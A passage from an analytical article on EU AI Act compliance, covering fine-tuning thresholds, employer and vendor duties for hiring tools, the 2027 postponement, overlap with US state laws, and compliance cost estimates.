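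The threshold is only indicative, however. The legal test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small training run can sometimes do that, for example by removing a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg would consider the change in risk, not computing alone. Endal and colleagues report that the pair's view of substantial modifications includes fine-tuning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Under that approach, many more companies would be model providers.

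The Commission has kept its threshold so far. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and shows no revision of the 2025 text. A company that fine-tunes a model can protect itself with little effort by recording what data it used, how much computing the training took and how the model's behavior changed. It would want those records anyway to find out why a tool had started to produce bad results.

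None of this changes the company's role for the AI system. If the agency fine-tunes a model for its own hiring tool, it is still the provider of a high-risk system, even though it stays far below the model threshold.

### When the vendor won't share

The law supports Trustible's main point. An employer that buys a hiring tool is still responsible for the tool's inputs, for human oversight, for the logs the employer controls and for telling applicants, and it can't hand those duties back by contract. But a company that uses a tool as sold isn't responsible for the vendor's training data, technical file or conformity assessment. Trustible went too far in 2024 when it warned that organizations using a non-compliant model for a high-risk purpose "may risk facing consequences". The warning is fair for a company building its own high-risk system, because that company will need the model's documentation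 for its own file. For a company that buys a finished tool, the risk is mostly practical, because the vendor might have to withdraw or change the product.

A company's role also affects what it can demand. From December 2027, the vendor of a high-risk tool has to supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight. An employer that doesn't receive them can complain to the national authority, and it shouldn't use the tool until it has instructions to follow. The employer has no direct right to the underlying model's documentation, which goes to companies that build systems. A company that builds its own tool does have that right, and it can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider under Article 89.

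Until then, an employer mostly has to rely on the contract, and it may have to do so for longer if the vendor's tool is old enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. The useful terms are specific: a written statement of the intended purpose, access to logs, test results for the kind of job in question, and notice before the vendor changes the model. A small customer may not get all of these from a large supplier, but its best chance is before it signs.

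The employer can also test the tool without the vendor's help, if the contract allows it. It could run 500 old applications through the tool twice, changing only the first names between runs, and count how many candidates move into or out of the top 50. It would first need to run the unchanged applications twice, because some tools give different rankings each time. Data-protection law normally makes it difficult to check for bias by ethnicity or health. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for certain processing of this kind, which may make such checks easier.

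If the vendor still won't explain the tool and the tests look bad, the employer can use it for a less sensitive task or buy a different one. Trustible applied a similar standard when it rated models, asking whether a deployer would have enough information to tell if the model suited a given task.

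## Whether to prepare early for a law that is costly and still changing

After a company has listed its AI uses and worked out its role in each, it still has to decide how much to spend before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Kierce would build a governance program around requirements that many AI laws share, such as an inventory, transparency, accountability, risk assessment, human oversight and documentation, and then map each new law onto it. If lawmakers move a date or reword an article, the company can update the mapping without rebuilding the program.

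Trustible's product similarly maps one inventory onto several sets of rules. According to *Trustible*, an entry in a software directory, these include the AI Act, Colorado's AI law and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

The weak point in the argument is that laws often cover the same topics but differ in what they require. "Human oversight" appears in many AI policies, but the AI Act requires an employer to assign people with the competence and authority to oversee a hiring tool. A company that has only written a general commitment to oversight would still have most of that work to do.

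### How much work carries over to US state law

An American vendor may have to follow both EU and US state rules for the same product. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that a US state's law may apply to a system used in the EU if, for example, the system's provider has its headquarters in that state.

Work on notices to job applicants is fairly reusable from one law to another. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions. The AI Act will require a similar notice for high-risk hiring tools. The wording may differ, but an inventory of which tools affect which applicants is useful for complying with both laws.

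The vendor's conformity assessment doesn't carry over to Illinois, because the Illinois law has no equivalent. Illinois forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics such as race, but the AI Act has no specific ban on this.

A company can use the same record-keeping practices in the EU and California only if it follows the stricter rule. The AI Act will require employers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while California's employment regulations require them to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A company that kept records only for the European minimum would delete some it needs in California.

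Kierce's approach therefore saves employers more work than it saves vendors. Employers mostly have to give notices, keep records and supervise the tool, and similar duties exist elsewhere, whereas a vendor's largest costs come from requirements specific to the EU.

### The case for spending later

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Digital Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only gave itself more time. She is mostly right in the case of a CV-sorting tool, because its maker will face nearly all the same duties sixteen months later.

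Some of the other changes are more than cosmetic. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality-management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the Omnibus gives small and medium-sized firms a simplified version that had been reserved for the very smallest. Chambers also describes a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector-specific law already protects people at least as well.

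*EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) summarizes an article in *The National Interest* by Lily Haak, a fellow at the Lexington Institute, an American think tank. Haak argues that a young firm has to pay for documentation and risk management before it knows whether its product will sell. A fixed cost of €200,000 comes to €20,000 per customer for a vendor with ten customers and €200 for one with a thousand. Haak expects higher prices, later launches and a more concentrated market. The arithmetic behind these predictions is sound.

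Small firms also have a reason to wait for harmonized standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies are writing for the Act. Following them will give a provider a legal presumption that its system complies with the requirements they cover. Without them, the provider must decide for itself what counts as adequate data or accuracy and defend that decision to an authority. In its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months because the standards were coming too slowly. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* attributes some of the trouble to disputes among the experts over working methods, participation and governance.

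A startup that guesses now what the final standards will require could guess wrong, because they may suit the procedures that large companies already have. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, large multinational companies dominate the standards committees and smaller firms have much less say.

In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on EU competitiveness, called for a pause to the AI Act (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* quotes him as wanting to stop the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". The EU had rejected similar calls from industry that summer. When the European Commission proposed its own delay that November, it warned that the missing standards and authorities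 could significantly raise compliance costs.

Companies that waited were lucky. Negotiations over the amendment collapsed on 28 April 2026 after twelve hours, and Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the answer to whether firms should plan for the original August deadline was "complicated". Lawmakers then postponed the deadline with six days to spare. A vendor that had paid for full compliance by August had done so more than a year early, but one that had done nothing would have been in serious trouble if the talks had failed again.

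Nemko's *AI Trust Mark* cites the EU's Radio Equipment Directive as a precedent against waiting. Many manufacturers put off work on the directive until the standards came out, then found that the work took far longer than expected and that conformity assessments had become a bottleneck. Nemko sells assessments, so it benefits from this argument. The bottleneck also matters much less to the maker of a hiring tool, who can do the assessment in-house, than to the maker of a surgical robot, who needs an outside body to do it.

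### The case against postponement

A delay to the AI Act that saves a vendor money also leaves the people assessed with its product less protected. In July 2025, more than 50 organizations, including Access Now and the European Consumer Organisation, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to oppose a delay. Euronews (2025) quotes them as objecting to deregulation "in the absence of credible evidence that this would be necessary or effective".

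A hiring tool that ranks 2,000 applicants a month will rank 32,000 during the sixteen-month postponement. During that time, none of them can use the Act's right to an explanation, and the Act doesn't yet require the employer to keep the tool's logs. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law still protect these applicants, but without records they will find it harder to prove that something went wrong.

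Some of the postponement's effects will last beyond December 2027, because it gives vendors sixteen more months to market products that will qualify for the exemption for older high-risk systems.

Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe called the "stop the clock" idea a "vicious circle", in which member states respond with delays of their own. After Parliament adopted the amendment, The Good Lobby, a civil-society group, wrote that "a delay is not a solution" and noted that some of the infrastructure the Act needs was still unfinished.

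That last point also supports the other side, because the rules might have done little for a rejected applicant in August 2026 in a country with no supervisory authority and no finished standards. IAPP's *Don't abandon our values* takes a middle position, saying that a few more months of preparation might be "imperative" but a long suspension would be a major strategic error. The sixteen-month delay is longer than a few months, and it will have been worthwhile only if the standards and authorities are ready when it ends.

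### What the cost estimates count

One widely circulated figure for the cost of a high-risk system is about €29,300 a year, and another is between €23,850 and €40,400. They measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that one confirms the other.

The first is a rounded version of the €29,277 in SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics 2026*, which also gives about €52,000 a year for a single high-risk system. The €29,277 probably comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues prepared for the Commission in late 2020. They estimated compliance costs at 17% of spending on an AI system. The Commission took a system costing about €170,000 as its typical case, and 17% of that is €28,900. If so, the "2026" statistic is older than the Commission's first draft of the Act.

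The 17% is also close to a worst case. It applies in full only to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements, according to *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) by CEPS, the think tank that led the study. CEPS was responding to the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, which had put the Act's total cost at more than €30 billion by 2025, apparently by applying the 17% to all investment in AI. CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would bear the cost, which would reduce the total to about €3 billion.

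CEPS separately estimated that setting up the quality-management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because most AI makers already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is plausible for a medical-device company but much less so for a three-person startup that sells hiring software.

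The second figure, €23,850 to €40,400, is a Commission estimate from April 2026, according to 송's summary of Haak's article. It includes the cost of determining a system's legal classification and duties and adapting existing quality procedures. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the estimate covers only systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems will cost more. Both accounts are second-hand, so a company should check the Commission's own calculation before using the figure in a budget.

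Industry estimates are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study for an annual operating cost of €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. That study, *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), draws on interviews with 23 organizations, including the model developer Mistral and the defense company Helsing. Interviews with so few organizations can show what worries them but are a poor basis for estimating an average cost.

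| Estimate | When made | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €29,277 a year per system | Probably late 2020 | Meeting the requirements from nothing, without a quality-management system |
| €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Late 2020 | A new quality-management system, which several products can share |
| €300,000 a year | 2025 | Operating costs, including certification and personnel |
| €23,850–40,400 per system | April 2026 | Extra work on systems already under product-safety and quality rules |

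A hiring-software startup with no quality-management system would spend about €222,000 to €359,000 in the first year and about €101,000 in each later year, based on the sum of the two CEPS estimates. The simplified rules for small firms may reduce these costs, while inflation and the additions to the final law tend to raise them. An employer that uses the tool as sold doesn't need a quality-management system, so it avoids most of these costs.

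### What to do now and what to leave

These figures suggest doing some of the work now and the rest later. Decision Focus, a software vendor, advises companies to use the extra time to build an inventory, assign owners, decide how to classify systems and plan their documentation. Credo AI, a competitor of Trustible, calls the 2027 and 2028 deadlines "the floor" for building governance. Vendors have a commercial reason to give this advice, but Decision Focus's list is sensible because little of it depends on the missing standards. A company also needs an inventory now to find its chatbots and any prohibited uses, because the rules on both already apply.

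A small vendor can reasonably put off expensive items, such as a full quality-management system and the final technical file, until the standards are closer to completion, but it should start collecting the evidence for that file now. If it trains a model in 2026 without recording where the data came from, it may not be able to trace the sources in 2027. Taylor Wessing's *2026 the year AI grows up* expects preparation to continue whatever the date, which is clearly right for this kind of record.

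A small company doesn't need special software for any of this. A firm with five AI tools can keep its inventory in a spreadsheet. Trustible's product makes more sense for a company that has hundreds of AI uses, must follow several legal systems and has reviewers in different departments.

### Kierce's forecast for 2026

Kierce predicted that in 2026 it would become essential for companies to keep monitoring how their AI systems perform after release and to be able to show records whenever someone asks for them.

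The EU's rules only partly matched his forecast. Most of those that became enforceable in 2026 covered disclosure and marking, one further prohibition, and the supervision of model providers. Lawmakers postponed the duties closest to what he predicted, which require companies to monitor high-risk systems and keep those systems' logs.

The Commission can now order model providers to hand over documents as evidence. Ordinary companies have much less to prove. An employer can use a dated screenshot to show that its chatbot identifies itself as AI, and repeat the check after each update.

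His forecast may have held up better in the market. Mills reports that vendor contracts increasingly include warranties about AI compliance and that buyers ask for documented governance. Mills gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether these practices are now normal or still limited to large and heavily regulated buyers.

### Kierce's commercial interest and the insurance test

On 8 October 2025, Trustible announced a partnership with the insurance firm Armilla, which gave Kierce another reason to recommend thorough records. The deal gives Trustible's customers an easier path to Armilla's cover, so the records they keep for compliance can also help sell them insurance. Kierce said that companies need "operational tools and safety nets to manage AI risk at scale". Armilla, a managing general agent that arranges policies on behalf of insurers, lists model errors, hallucinations and regulatory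 violations among the AI failures it covers (Armilla AI, 2025).

Insurance could in principle test his claims, because if well-governed companies had fewer losses, insurers could charge them less and still make money. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, another article on the OECD's AI site, argues for this approach at a time when insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Armilla AI's *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* (2025) also anticipates lower premiums for better governance, but it reports no discount for Trustible's customers and no data on claims. Managing general agents usually earn commission while the insurers behind them pay the losses, so the partnership is weaker evidence than a discount from an insurer would be. A policy also may not cover a customer's AI Act fines, since many European countries restrict insurance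 against regulatory penalties.

Independent evidence about the software is thin. The directory reports finding no publicly readable user ratings for Trustible on G2 or Gartner Peer Insights, two software review sites, as of September 2026. Trustible describes a customer that doubled its number of AI uses, which is evidence about adoption, but those uses could have been badly classified. The Siemens researchers tested a similar questionnaire but had no comparison group that worked without it.

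A prospective buyer could test the software during a free trial. It could ask a lawyer to classify 40 of its AI uses, and have one group of staff classify the same uses with the software and another with a spreadsheet and the Commission's draft guidelines. The buyer could then compare how many high-risk uses each group missed and how many hours each took, which would be better evidence than any of the announcements.
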